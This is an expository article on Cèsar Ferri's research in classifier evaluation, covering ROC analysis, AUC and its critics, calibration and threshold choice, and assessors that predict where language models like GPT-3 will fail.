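# Cèsar Ferri on AI evaluation and predictable AI

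## Ferri's career and his early work on measuring classifiers, 1999–2009

Cèsar Ferri Ramírez is a professor of computer science at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV) in Spain. He studies how to measure what machine learning models can do and how to tell when to trust their output. Some of his recent work is in predictable AI, the study of how to anticipate whether an AI system will succeed at a task before anyone relies on it. His earlier work deals with classifiers, learned models that assign each case to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail.

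Ferri's university page, as of July 2026, outlines his career. He took a master's degree in computer science at the UPV in 1998 and a doctorate there in 2003. His doctorate applied declarative languages, in which the programmer states what must hold and leaves the order of the steps to the computer, to machine learning. Since 1999 he has worked in the DMIP research group, now part of VRAIN, the Valencian Research Institute for AI. He also belongs to the Valencian graduate school and research network for AI, has been assistant dean for industry relations at the university's computer science school since 2009, and is an organiser of the IJCLR 2026 conference. His profile at ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, lists his fields as automated machine learning and robust, trustworthy machine learning.

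Ferri wrote most of his papers with others. His recurring co-authors in DMIP's *Publications* list are José Hernández-Orallo, María José Ramírez-Quintana and Fernando Martínez-Plumed, all from Valencia, and Peter Flach of the University of Bristol. Lexin Zhou and Wout Schellaert joined the work from 2022. In 2003, Ferri and Hernández-Orallo thanked Flach for introducing them to ROC analysis, the method behind most of their early papers on evaluation. Their first paper with him on the subject grew out of research stays in Bristol in late 2001.

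### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A classifier that sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative, usually gives each case a score, which is higher when the case looks more like a positive. It classifies cases that score above a decision threshold as positive and those below it as negative. The simplest measure of the result is accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly.

A useless model can have high accuracy. In a technical report, *Volume Under the ROC Surface for Multi-class Problems*, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Salido (2003) give the example of a dataset in which 85% of the cases belong to one class. A model that assigns every case to that class is right 85% of the time but has learned nothing. Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, although declaring a dangerous system safe is normally far more serious than declaring a safe one dangerous. If the cost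 of each kind of error is known, a model can be judged by its total cost, but these costs are often unknown when the model is built, or change later.

Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis deals with this by measuring the two kinds of error separately. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier calls positive, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it calls positive. Each threshold produces one pair of rates. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom.

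Suppose a model gives two positive cases scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two negative cases scores of 0.7 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.8, it correctly classifies one of the two positives and raises no false alarms, so the ROC curve passes through a false positive rate of 0 and a true positive rate of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 misclassifies the negative at 0.7 as positive, and lowering it to 0.5 correctly classifies the second positive. Accuracy goes from 75% to 50% and back to 75% across these three thresholds, although the model has not changed.

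The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the sweep in a single number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. The four cases form four pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive at 0.9 scores above both negatives, and the positive at 0.6 scores above the negative at 0.2 but below the one at 0.7. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

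By choosing at random between two classifiers in the right proportion, one can reach any point on the straight line that joins them in the diagram. A classifier below such a line therefore never has the lowest expected cost, whatever the misclassification costs and however common each class is. Only the classifiers on the upper boundary of the set's convex hull are worth keeping.

### Decision trees that rank

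A decision tree passes each case through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf is normally labelled with the majority class among the training cases that reached it. The tree is then one classifier, represented by one point in the ROC diagram. In *Learning Decision Trees Using the Area Under the ROC Curve*, Ferri, Flach and Hernández-Orallo (2002) observed that the leaves can be relabelled after training, and that each relabelling gives a different classifier. A tree with *n* leaves has 2ⁿ possible labellings, which is more than a million for 20 leaves.

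They proved that at most *n* + 1 of these are worth considering. Suppose correct answers cost nothing. Labelling a leaf positive is then the cheaper option whenever its share of positives is at least

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed positive).

This cost ratio is the same for all leaves. When it is close to 1, every mixed leaf should be labelled negative. As it falls, the leaves switch to positive one at a time, starting with the one that has the highest share of positives. Sorting the leaves by that share is therefore enough to find every labelling that could be optimal for some set of costs.

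The paper's own example has three leaves. The first holds 5 positives and 1 negative, the second 4 and 2, the third 3 and 5. Of the eight labellings, four survive:

| Leaves labelled positive | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0.125 | 0.417 |
| First and second | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

If both errors are equally bad, the ratio is 0.5 and the third row is best. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the ratio is 0.75 and only the first leaf should be labelled positive. Whoever applies the tree can make that choice when they use it, without retraining. Joining the four points gives an AUC of about 0.72, which describes the tree better than the accuracy of any one row when it isn't yet known how bad each error is.

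If AUC is the right way to judge a finished tree, it may also be the right way to grow one. At every step a tree-building algorithm compares candidate tests and keeps the one that splits the examples best. The standard criteria rate a split by the impurity of the resulting groups, meaning how mixed their classes are, averaged by group size. The new criterion, AUCsplit, treats the groups under a split as the leaves of a tiny tree and computes its AUC. For a two-way split this comes to

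AUCsplit = ½ (*p*₁/*p* − *n*₁/*n* + 1),

where *p* and *n* are the positives and negatives before the split, and *p*₁ and *n*₁ are those in the group richer in positives. Consider a split of 10 positives and 10 negatives into groups of 8 and 2 and of 2 and 8. Its AUC is 0.8. Now consider 16 positives and 4 negatives that a test divides into two identical groups of 8 and 2. The average impurity is exactly the same as before, but the AUC is 0.5, which correctly says that the test was worthless. An impurity criterion finds this out only by comparing the groups with their parent.

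The experiments used 25 public datasets, with classes merged into two where a dataset had more. The first experiments compared four existing criteria. Their accuracy hardly differed, but their mean AUC ranged from 71.1 (on a scale of 100) for expected error to 85.5 for Gain Ratio, the criterion used by the popular C4.5 algorithm. The next experiments compared AUCsplit with Gain Ratio over ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation, a procedure that repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest. AUCsplit was significantly better in AUC on 11 datasets, tied on 11 and worse on 3. In accuracy, it was better on 8, tied on 13 and worse on 4.

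The average AUC rose only slightly, from 85.8 to 86.2, and the threshold for significance was a lenient 0.1. The AUC changed much more on individual datasets. It rose from 84.6 to 94.8 on a thyroid dataset and dropped from 85.1 to 63.5 on a hepatitis dataset of only 83 patients. The abstract's claim of "equal or better" results therefore holds for most of the datasets but is badly wrong for at least one.

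A second test, closer to the purpose of the method, used the six datasets in which the rarer class made up less than 15% of the examples. Ferri and colleagues changed the class proportions at test time. With the original proportions, accuracy was 98.0% for Gain Ratio and 98.5% for AUCsplit. With the proportions reversed, it fell to 87.8% for Gain Ratio and 91.4% for AUCsplit. Two of the six datasets showed no benefit, but overall the advantage of AUCsplit grew as the class proportions moved away from those in training, which is when a method that ranks well should help. The same three researchers then worked on trees that output probabilities. In *Improving the AUC of Probabilistic Estimation Trees*, they estimated the probability at a leaf from the class proportions at every node on the path to it, instead of from the leaf alone.

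### From an area to a volume

A classifier with two classes can make two kinds of error, so its error rates can be plotted in two dimensions. With three classes there are six kinds of error, since a case from any class can be mistaken for either of the others. In general, *c* classes need *c*(*c* − 1) dimensions, and the counterpart of the area under the curve (AUC) is the volume under a surface in that many dimensions. Researchers knew this in principle but used substitutes, the best known being David Hand and Robert Till's average of the AUCs for all pairs of classes. No one knew how closely these substitutes approximated the true volume.

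In the conference version of *Volume under the ROC Surface for Multi-class Problems*, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Salido (2003) computed the actual volume for three classes. They plotted error rates on every axis, so the perfect classifier sits at the origin, and measured the volume of the region containing all the classifiers that a given classifier makes redundant.

The largest possible value is 1/8. Six numbers between 0 and 1 can describe a three-class classifier only if the two error rates for each actual class add up to no more than 1. Two random numbers meet this condition with probability one half, so for three classes the space of all classifiers has volume (½)³ = 1/8. A perfect classifier reaches the largest value because it rules out all of that space.

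Guessing gives the smallest value. A guesser ignores the case and predicts each class with a fixed probability. It makes a real classifier redundant if it does at least as well on every kind of error. Some guesser does so when three rates, one for each predicted class, sum to at least 1: the smaller of the two rates at which cases from the other classes are assigned to that class. An estimate from a million random points put the volume of the region meeting this condition at 0.00556, and an exact geometric method agreed with the conjectured value of 1/180. Guessing scores half of the maximum area with two classes but only about 1/23 of the maximum volume with three, so scores in the two settings are not directly comparable.

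Each classifier rules out everything that is worse than it in all six respects, and the calculation has to include that whole region. Ferri and colleagues did this with a solver for systems of linear inequalities. Taking the hull of only the perfect classifier, as a single point, and the corners of the guessing region gives 1/120, far below the correct value of 1/8.

The technical report lists volumes for a few sample classifiers, two of which show what the extra dimensions capture. Both correctly classify every example of one class and half the examples of each of the other two. The first assigns all its misclassified examples to the class it gets entirely right, while the second confuses the two weaker classes with each other. Any average of per-class accuracy is the same for both, but their exact volumes are 0.0342 and 0.0311, respectively. Estimates from random sampling were slightly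 lower but in the same order.

The solver was practical for three or four classes but not for many more, so the choice of substitute still mattered. The team generated 100 random three-class classifiers, ranked them by true volume, and counted how often each substitute ordered a pair differently. Accuracy ordered 8.7% of pairs differently. Three variants built on Hand and Till's idea did worse, at 9.7% to 14.1%. The best substitute, at 5.9%, was a generalised mean of the per-class accuracies, between the arithmetic and the geometric mean. It had an advantage, because the researchers had tuned its exponent by experiment. The ranking also covers only models that output a class without scores. For models that output scores, the best measure in preliminary experiments was the AUC of each class against all the others, averaged over the classes.

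### Passing a case on, or declining it

ROC analysis as described so far assumes that the classifier must answer every time. Two papers from 2004 dropped that assumption. The general idea is the reject option, a rule by which a system declines a case, or hands it to someone else, when success looks unlikely. This idea predates Ferri's work. Tortorella (2000) had argued in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* that giving no answer is better when a wrong one is expensive enough. If an error costs ten times as much as sending the case to a human expert, it is cheaper on average to send every case whose chance of error is above one in ten.

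With two thresholds, 0.8 and 0.5, the classifier declines any case that scores between them. Of the four cases from earlier, it answers only those at 0.9 and 0.2, and gets both right. Accuracy rises to 100%, but coverage, the share of cases that receive an answer, falls to 50%. Neither figure is very informative without the other. Ferri and Hernández-Orallo studied models of this kind in "Cautious Classifiers", a paper for the first international workshop on ROC Analysis in Artificial Intelligence, held in Valencia on 22 August 2004. The computer science bibliography dblp lists both of them among the workshop's four editors, with Nicolas Lachiche and Flach.

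In *Delegating Classifiers* (2004), Ferri, Flach and Hernández-Orallo passed the cases that one classifier declines to a second classifier. The first keeps the examples on which its predictions look reliable, and the second trains on the rest, so it can specialise in them. Repeating this step can extend the chain to any length.

The natural alternatives were bagging and boosting, which train many models and combine their votes. Delegation was "not far behind" them in accuracy. It needed less computation, since each model in the chain trains on fewer examples than the one before, and it was easier to explain, since every answer comes from a single identifiable model. The chain could also be simplified afterwards by removing the parts that delegate.

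The weak point of such a scheme is the rule for handing a case over. The first model's low confidence shows that a case is hard for that model, but not whether the next one will get it right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies this limitation in cascades, which run models in sequence to save computation. *Is the acquisition worth the cost?* (Regol, Cotnareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds an explicit penalty for handing over, which the first stage must take into account. Ferri's later group instead used assessors, separate models that predict how well a given system will do on a given case.

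### Eighteen measures compared

By the mid-2000s researchers had many measures of classifier quality but little evidence on whether different measures would lead them to choose different classifiers. In *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification* (2009), Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu tested 18 measures, which they sorted into three families. The first, which includes accuracy, is based on the number of wrong decisions. The second, which includes AUC, depends only on how the classifier ranks the cases. The third uses the predicted probabilities themselves, and includes the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) and measures of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

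The team trained six standard learning algorithms on 30 datasets, half with two classes and half with more, and ran each combination 100 times, for 18,000 results. They computed how strongly every pair of measures correlated within each dataset, then averaged the correlations over the datasets. A rank correlation near 1 means two measures would nearly always pick the same model.

Measures within each of the first two families gave very similar results. Accuracy and the kappa statistic, which corrects accuracy for chance agreement, correlated at 0.98. Four ways of extending AUC to several classes correlated at 0.97 or above, so studies that used different versions remain comparable. Agreement between the families was much weaker. Accuracy and AUC correlated at only about 0.7, and no measure outside the AUC family correlated with it above 0.82. A researcher who selects models by accuracy will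 regularly choose a different model from one who selects by AUC.

A measure's name was a poor guide to how it behaved. Two measures that their inventors had presented as refinements of AUC, one of them from Ferri's own group, correlated with it at roughly 0.45 to 0.58 and behaved like simple averages of the predicted probabilities. The linear correlation between the two measures of calibration was only 0.42.

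Log loss was the most unusual of the probability measures, and its correlation with the plain probability averages was 0.14 or less. It penalises a prediction by the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. The team capped it by replacing zero probabilities with 0.00001, which still penalises one such mistake more than sixteen times as heavily as an even-odds guess. A 2004 study by Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil had found that log loss and squared error were close, but Ferri and colleagues did not. They suspected that the difference came from the handling of zeros and the earlier study's restriction to two-class problems.

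The correlations between measures depended on the kind of dataset, most of all on the balance between classes. The measures that count errors were practically interchangeable on balanced datasets but diverged on imbalanced ones, because they give different weight to rare classes. Correlations among the other measures also fell on imbalanced datasets. The paper's introduction says that the measures also diverge more on problems with many classes and on small datasets, but its detailed results are less clear on both points. Correlations were slightly stronger with many classes than with two, except among the AUC variants, which are identical when there are only two classes. AUC grouped with the error-counting measures on small datasets, while on large ones AUC and log loss separated from all the other measures.

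None of this identifies a best measure, and *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) still treats the choice as dependent on which aspect of performance matters in the problem. The 2009 comparison also showed that none of the 18 measures used both the class the model chose and the probability behind that choice. Ferri and his co-authors thought such a measure would be useful because in some applications a poor probability estimate does harm only when the decision is also wrong.

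## Decision costs, thresholds and calibration, 2009–2019

The people who test a classifier often don't know the conditions in which others will use it. The harm of missing a disease may depend on the treatments a clinic can offer, and the risk a bank can accept on a loan may depend on interest rates. The share of positive cases also varies by place and over time. The costs of the two kinds of error and the class proportions make up the operating condition. Someone who knows the operating condition can look for the threshold with the lowest cost, but otherwise they need a measure that averages performance over many possible conditions.

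AUC seemed to be such a measure because it covers every threshold. In a paper on when AUC is suitable for judging classifiers, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) estimated that more than 6,000 papers a year used it. David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, had already been arguing for several years that most of those papers should not use it.

### Hand's objection to AUC

The argument uses the cost ratio from the work on decision trees, here called *c*, which rises as false alarms become more costly relative to missed positives. If π₊ and π₋ are the shares of positives and negatives, the loss at a given threshold is

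loss = 2 [*c* π₋ × false positive rate + (1 − *c*) π₊ × (1 − true positive rate)].

When both errors are equally bad, *c* is 0.5 and the loss is simply the error rate.

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, assumed that the user picks the threshold with the smallest loss for each value of *c*. If the scores are accurate probabilities, that threshold is *c* itself, as it was for the leaves of a decision tree. Every cost ratio then has its own threshold, so an average over thresholds is also an average over cost ratios.

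Hand then showed that if each threshold is weighted by how often the classifier's own scores fall there, the average minimum loss is 4π₊π₋(1 − AUC). AUC therefore mainly reflects the losses when false alarms are much less serious than misses if the classifier gives most cases a score near 0.1, whereas it mainly reflects the losses when the two errors are about equally bad if the scores cluster around 0.5. But missing a tumour is equally bad whichever software read the scan. Hand compared ranking classifiers by AUC to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then declaring the one with the larger number taller.

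Hand's examples show how much the weights can differ. Two ROC curves had the same AUC of 0.75, but the implied weights gave a probability of about 0.7 that the two errors were equally serious for one curve and zero for the other. On a small set of bank customers, two logistic regression models had AUCs of 0.567 and 0.591, but the model with the lower AUC performed better when Hand applied the same cost weights to both.

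Hand made that comparison with the H measure, which averages the minimum loss over a fixed distribution of cost ratios and expresses the result as an improvement on a classifier that cannot separate the classes. The default distribution peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at the extremes. Hand called this choice arbitrary and told anyone who knew more about their own costs to use a different distribution. He argued that the default was still fair if it was applied to every classifier.

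### The reply and what it leaves open

The objection depends on the assumption that users always find the best threshold for their costs. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, dropped it. They thought it too optimistic: users may know nothing about ROC curves, and a threshold that is best on one set of data may not be best on the next. In their version, one draws a cost ratio at random, with all values equally likely, and separately picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold. For a large dataset, the average loss is then

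expected loss = π₊π₋(1 − 2 AUC) + ½.

The thresholds still come from the classifier's own scores, but the weight given to each cost ratio no longer depends on the classifier. A higher AUC always means a lower expected loss.

For example, the four cases from the previous section are, from highest score to lowest, a positive, a negative, a positive and a negative. A threshold can go in five places: above all of them, below all of them or in one of the three gaps. The error rates at these five places are 50%, 25%, 50%, 25% and 50%, for an average of 40%. If both positives ranked above both negatives, the average would be 30%. The formula gives 37.5% and 25% because it omits a correction that matters only for tiny datasets.

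Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of a quarter when the classes are balanced and the threshold is chosen at random, because most such thresholds are poor. Flach and colleagues also pointed out that the area under the cost curve, which Chris Drummond and Robert Holte had already proposed, is a simpler tool than the H measure for anyone who wants to assume optimal thresholds. The cost curve plots the lowest achievable loss against the operating condition. The H measure differs from this area only in its weights and in its dependence on the class proportions.

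Hand and Anagnostopoulos accepted the algebra but not the conclusion. They argued in 2013 that the problem does not come from costs, because AUC is also a linear function of the average proportion of cases classified correctly, and the thresholds in that average again depend on the classifier's own scores. If scores are probabilities, they wrote, beliefs about which threshold will be needed should not change with the model. They made an exception for screening, where a clinic or a bank can investigate only a certain share of cases and sets the threshold to match. AUC treats all classifiers alike in that setting, but using it amounts to assuming that the clinic or bank is as likely to want to follow up almost everyone as hardly anyone.

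Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, called the 2011 derivation correct but made the same point with the example of a disease that affects one person in two million. No one screening for it would flag 90% of the population. They also asked why anyone who ignores the costs when setting a threshold would want to vary it at all, since the single threshold that is best for the average cost would do better. This seems to me the harder objection to answer, because it is about whether anyone would ever behave as the formula requires, and correct mathematics can't settle that.

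### A measure for each way of setting the threshold

A year later, the same three researchers described a more plausible user in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012). Its central idea is the threshold choice method, a rule that turns an operating condition into a threshold. A model that only outputs scores has no expected loss until someone adopts such a rule. If all cost ratios are equally likely, the expected loss under the rule is a familiar performance measure or a simple function of one.

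The paper's main example compares a naive Bayes model with a decision tree on the same test data. The naive Bayes model has the better AUC, at 0.791 against 0.671, while the tree has the better Brier score, at 0.231 against 0.328. The expected losses depend on the rule:

| How the user sets the threshold | Matching measure | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | Error rate | 0.510 | 0.375 |
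| At the cost ratio | Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of cases called negative equals the cost ratio | AUC | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| At the best point for each cost ratio | Refinement loss | 0.095 | 0.209 |

The tree is better under the first two rules and the naive Bayes model under the other two. The naive Bayes model ranks cases well but gives them misleading probabilities, so it does badly whenever the user treats its scores as true probabilities. The naive Bayes model with the third rule has the lowest loss in the table, excluding the last row, which assumes that the user always finds the perfect threshold. A reader could not have learned this from the model's AUC or Brier score without also knowing the rule.

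The third rule uses only the order of the scores. As false alarms become more expensive, the user flags a smaller share of the cases. The expected loss is

expected loss = π₊π₋(1 − 2 AUC) + ⅓.

With balanced classes, an AUC of 0.791 gives a loss of 0.25 × (1 − 1.582) + 0.333 = 0.188, as in the table. The formula is the one from 2011 with ⅓ in place of ½, so a user who knows the costs and acts on them reduces the loss by ½ − ⅓ = 1/6, however good or bad the model is. The complaint that the threshold ignores the costs does not apply to this version. The rule is still crude, because the share of cases it flags depends on the costs and not on how many positives there are. With balanced classes, even a perfect ranking has a loss of 1/12.

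The equal weighting of all cost ratios remains open to dispute. Hand had rejected it because it treats a ratio of a billion to one as being as likely as an even one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues agreed that it may be unrealistic for a particular application, but defended it as a simple reference point that makes the links to existing measures clear. Their preprint, *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011), announced the "vindication" of AUC against recent claims. In the more careful journal version, they noted that Hand objected to AUC only under optimal thresholds, and attributed the belief that AUC is fundamentally flawed to a widespread misreading of his papers.

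*Brier Curves* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) plots loss against the cost ratio for a user who follows the second rule and sets the threshold equal to that ratio. The area under the curve is the Brier score, and the height at any point is the model's loss at that cost ratio. *ROC Curves in Cost Space* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2013) draws the corresponding curve for the third rule, and the area under that curve is a linear function of AUC.

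### Calibration

Setting the threshold at the cost ratio is safe only if the scores are calibrated. For example, about 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8 should be positive. AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the cases. Halving every score in the four-case example leaves the AUC at 0.75 but raises the Brier score from 0.175 to 0.231. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 75% to 50%, because every score is now below the threshold.

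A standard decomposition splits the Brier score into calibration loss and refinement loss. Suppose a model gives ten cases a probability of 0.9 of being positive, and seven of them are. Its Brier score on these cases is 0.25. The calibration loss is the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual share of positives, (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. The refinement loss measures how mixed the group is, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Changing the stated probability to 0.7 removes the calibration loss, but only a model that distinguishes the positive cases from the negative ones can reduce the refinement loss. For a whole dataset, one averages both losses over groups of cases with similar scores. They add up exactly to the Brier score if all the cases in each group have the same score.

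Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proved that setting the threshold at the cost ratio is the best possible rule for a perfectly calibrated model. They also proved that the refinement loss, computed on the convex hull of the ROC curve, equals the expected loss of a user who always finds the best threshold. In the four-case example, the refinement loss is 0.125 both before and after halving the scores.

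To reach that figure in practice, one would have to recalibrate the scores. Isotonic regression does this by merging neighbouring cases whose outcomes are in the wrong order and giving them their average outcome. Here it would give the top case a probability of 1, the middle two 0.5 and the bottom one 0. A single case is too little evidence for certainty, and isotonic regression tends to overfit when data are scarce. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, often works better then.

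Both methods use only the score. *Similarity-Binning Averaging* (Bella, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana, 2009) also uses the case's original attributes. The method finds the *k* cases in a validation set that are most similar in both their attributes and the model's estimated probabilities, and averages over them to get a new probability. Two patients with the same score can therefore receive different probabilities if one resembles people for whom the model tends to be overconfident. In the experiments, the method did better than the usual ones on two measures of calibration.

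Since the new probabilities can put cases in a different order, the method can also change the AUC. Calibration also matters when the scores of several models are averaged. If one of two equally good models has its scores halved, it has half as much influence on the average, and the combined ranking may suffer even though each model's own ranking is unchanged. In *On the Effect of Calibration in Classifier Combination* (2013), the same four researchers calibrated models before combining them, after combining them, or both. They found that the result depends on the calibration of the individual models as well as their quality and diversity, and that similarity-binning averaging worked better for combinations than methods that preserve the order of the scores.

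### When the costs are themselves a guess

A user who sets the threshold from the cost ratio often has only an estimate of that ratio. Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Flach (2019) observed in *Setting decision thresholds when operating conditions are uncertain* that earlier work had averaged over many operating conditions but made each decision as if the condition were certain. They described the true condition by a probability distribution that depends on the estimated one, with perfect knowledge and complete ignorance as the extremes. They compared threshold rules in theory and in experiments with a range of learning algorithms, datasets and levels of uncertainty. The best rule for costs that are known with certainty can be a poor choice when the costs are uncertain.

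This follows from the 2012 results, in which the loss at any given threshold is linear in *c*, so only the average of the possible true values matters. If the estimate is 0.9 but the true ratio in such situations averages 0.7, the threshold for calibrated scores should be 0.7.

In the four-case example, a user who knows the cost ratio and sets the threshold at that value has an expected loss of 0.175, the Brier score. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 gives an expected loss of 0.25. Following a worthless estimate of the cost ratio amounts to choosing a threshold at random, which raises the expected loss to 0.35, the mean absolute gap between the scores and the outcomes. An estimate that is always either exactly right or worthless therefore beats the fixed threshold only if it is right more than about 57% of the time.

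The best choice of threshold also depends on the quality of the model's scores. For the decision tree in the table, the rule based on ranking has an expected loss of 0.248 when the costs are known and about 0.415 when the estimate of them is worthless, so a user with no useful information does better with the fixed threshold, which has a loss of 0.375. For the naive Bayes model, the loss from the same rule rises from 0.188 to about 0.355, still well below the fixed threshold's 0.510, because 0.5 is a very poor threshold for that model's scores.

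## Predicting where an AI system will succeed, from 2020

The measures in the previous sections describe a model over a whole set of cases. An average is little help to someone about to use the model, who usually has one case and wants to know whether the model will get it right. For example, the language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* that this score does not show which AIME questions the model can solve, and is even less informative about other mathematics tests. A forecaster who gave every AIME question a 79.8% chance of success would be well calibrated but would have an AUC of only 0.5, since the forecast is the same for the questions the model solves and the ones it fails.

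### Difficulty estimated from many systems

One clue to whether a model will succeed is how hard the instance is. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human tests, estimates difficulty from the results of many test-takers. In a common version, the chance that a system solves an instance is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the instance's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If its ability is one unit higher, its chance is 73% when *a* is 1 and 95% when *a* is 3.

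Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so a fitting procedure looks for the values of both that best explain the whole table of successes and failures. An instance that only the strongest systems solve gets a high difficulty value. If the stronger half of the systems solve one instance and a random half solve another, the first has high discrimination and the second has almost none, although their success rates are equal. The primer *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that an instance every system solves cannot be used to tell which system is better.

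In *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty* (2022), Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues applied these estimates to robustness. They reasoned that a failure is more unexpected on an easy instance than on a hard one. If two learning methods lose the same amount of accuracy when the data get noisier, the loss is more worrying for the one that fails on cases nearly every other method gets right. In *Unveiling the robustness of machine learning families* (2024), the same four researchers added noise to imitate real conditions and compared how different families of methods performed as difficulty changed. Their main result is a taxonomy that groups the families by how well they withstand noise and on which instances.

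IRT has two drawbacks for prediction. It can estimate an instance's difficulty only after many systems have attempted it, although a regression model can then learn to estimate difficulty from an instance's features. The estimates also depend on which systems were tested, so they go out of date as systems improve.

### Assessors and the reject option

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) proposed a more direct method in *Training on the Test Set*, which is to train a separate model, called an assessor, on individual test results. Developers usually average these results and make no further use of them. Each training record contains descriptions of a system and an instance, along with the result. The assessor learns from these records to estimate the probability of success for a new combination of system and instance.

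Ferri was not an author of that paper, but he and four colleagues carried out the first test on language models, *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2022). They tested whether a small assessor could predict a large language model's failures before the model was run. The ordinary reject option relies on the model's confidence in its answer, so the model has to run even when the user will discard the result.

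The test used 119 data-wrangling tasks, which involve converting dates, names, phone numbers and similar entries into a common format. Each prompt contained between zero and ten solved examples followed by a new entry to convert, and only an exact match counted as correct. The team had about 232,000 results from four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and 22 models in Google's BIG-G family. The models ranged from 2 million to 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The team put all results for the same question in either the training set or the test set, so the assessor could not learn about a test question from another model's attempt at it.

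The assessor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees trained on random parts of the data. It had 100 trees. Its inputs were simple facts about the text, such as whether an entry contained digits or started with a lower-case letter, together with the number of examples and the size and type of the language model. The team compared its predictions for GPT-3 with the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to its own answers:

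| Predictor | AUC | Brier score | Calibration loss | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 0.916 | 0.135 | 0.024 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3's own confidence | 0.929 | 0.110 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

The assessor was slightly worse on every measure. Most of the gap in Brier score, 0.019 out of 0.025, came from calibration, which a method such as isotonic regression might improve. But the assessor needed only about 1,450 comparisons per prediction, a tiny fraction of the computation in one run of GPT-3. For BIG-G, which had no recorded confidences to compare with, the assessor's AUC was 0.894 on one branch of the family and 0.884 on the other.

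Some of this success came from easy clues. Without information about which language model was answering or how large it was, the assessor's AUC over all the models fell from about 0.92 to 0.87. The assessor did more than tell large models from small ones, since its AUC was at least 0.90 within each of the four GPT-3 models. But it could also count the examples in the prompt, and each model's accuracy varied widely with that number.

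Zhou and colleagues then declined every GPT-3 case to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success:

| Decision | GPT-3 wrong | GPT-3 right |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 5,114 | 226 |
| Sent to GPT-3 | 6,004 | 13,481 |

Without the rule, GPT-3 is right in 13,707 of 24,825 cases, or 55.2%. With it, GPT-3 is right in 13,481 of the remaining 19,485, or 69.2%. The rule removes 46% of the failures and less than 2% of the correct answers. (The four counts add up to slightly more than the paper's stated test set of 24,604, but the difference is too small to matter.)

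The rule still fails to reject more than half of the failures. The table also shows the calibration problem, because GPT-3 would have answered 4.2% of the declined cases correctly, over four times the highest chance of success that the assessor predicted for any of them. Still, the rule avoids more than a fifth of the runs and loses few correct answers. The experiment covers only one kind of task, and the assessor's text features were designed for it.

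### The proposal for predictable AI

A year later, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues, 2023), which Ferri also co-authored, proposed a research field around this kind of prediction. The field covers any validity indicator, meaning a measurable outcome of using an AI system, such as correctness, safety, fairness or energy use. Predictions can range from the outcome of a single query to the state of the whole technology years ahead.

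The revised version of the paper illustrates the idea with six self-driving cars, all with an average success of 62.5%. The first car's results depend on how winding the road is, the second's on how foggy it is, and the next two cars' on both. The last two cars' results have no pattern that a simple formula in these two variables can capture. A passenger who knows the road and the weather can decide when to use the first four cars but has little basis for deciding when to use the last two.

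To measure the difference, the authors define unpredictability as the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a given family can achieve:

unpredictability = min over *p̂* in *F* of E[*S*(*p̂*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v*)].

Here *i* is the instance, *s* the system and *u* the user. *V* is the validity indicator and *v* its observed value. The predictor *p̂* comes from a family *F* with a limited budget of data, computation or parameters, and *S* is a loss such as the Brier score.

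Suppose that every trip either succeeds or fails. A predictor that uses only the average success rate gives each trip a 62.5% chance of success, for a Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. If the first car succeeds on all roads below a certain windingness and fails on the rest, a predictor that uses windingness can bring the score close to zero. For the last two cars, a predictor from the same simple family can hardly improve on 0.234, though a more powerful one might. Any randomness in the outcomes limits how low the score can go, however powerful the predictor is.

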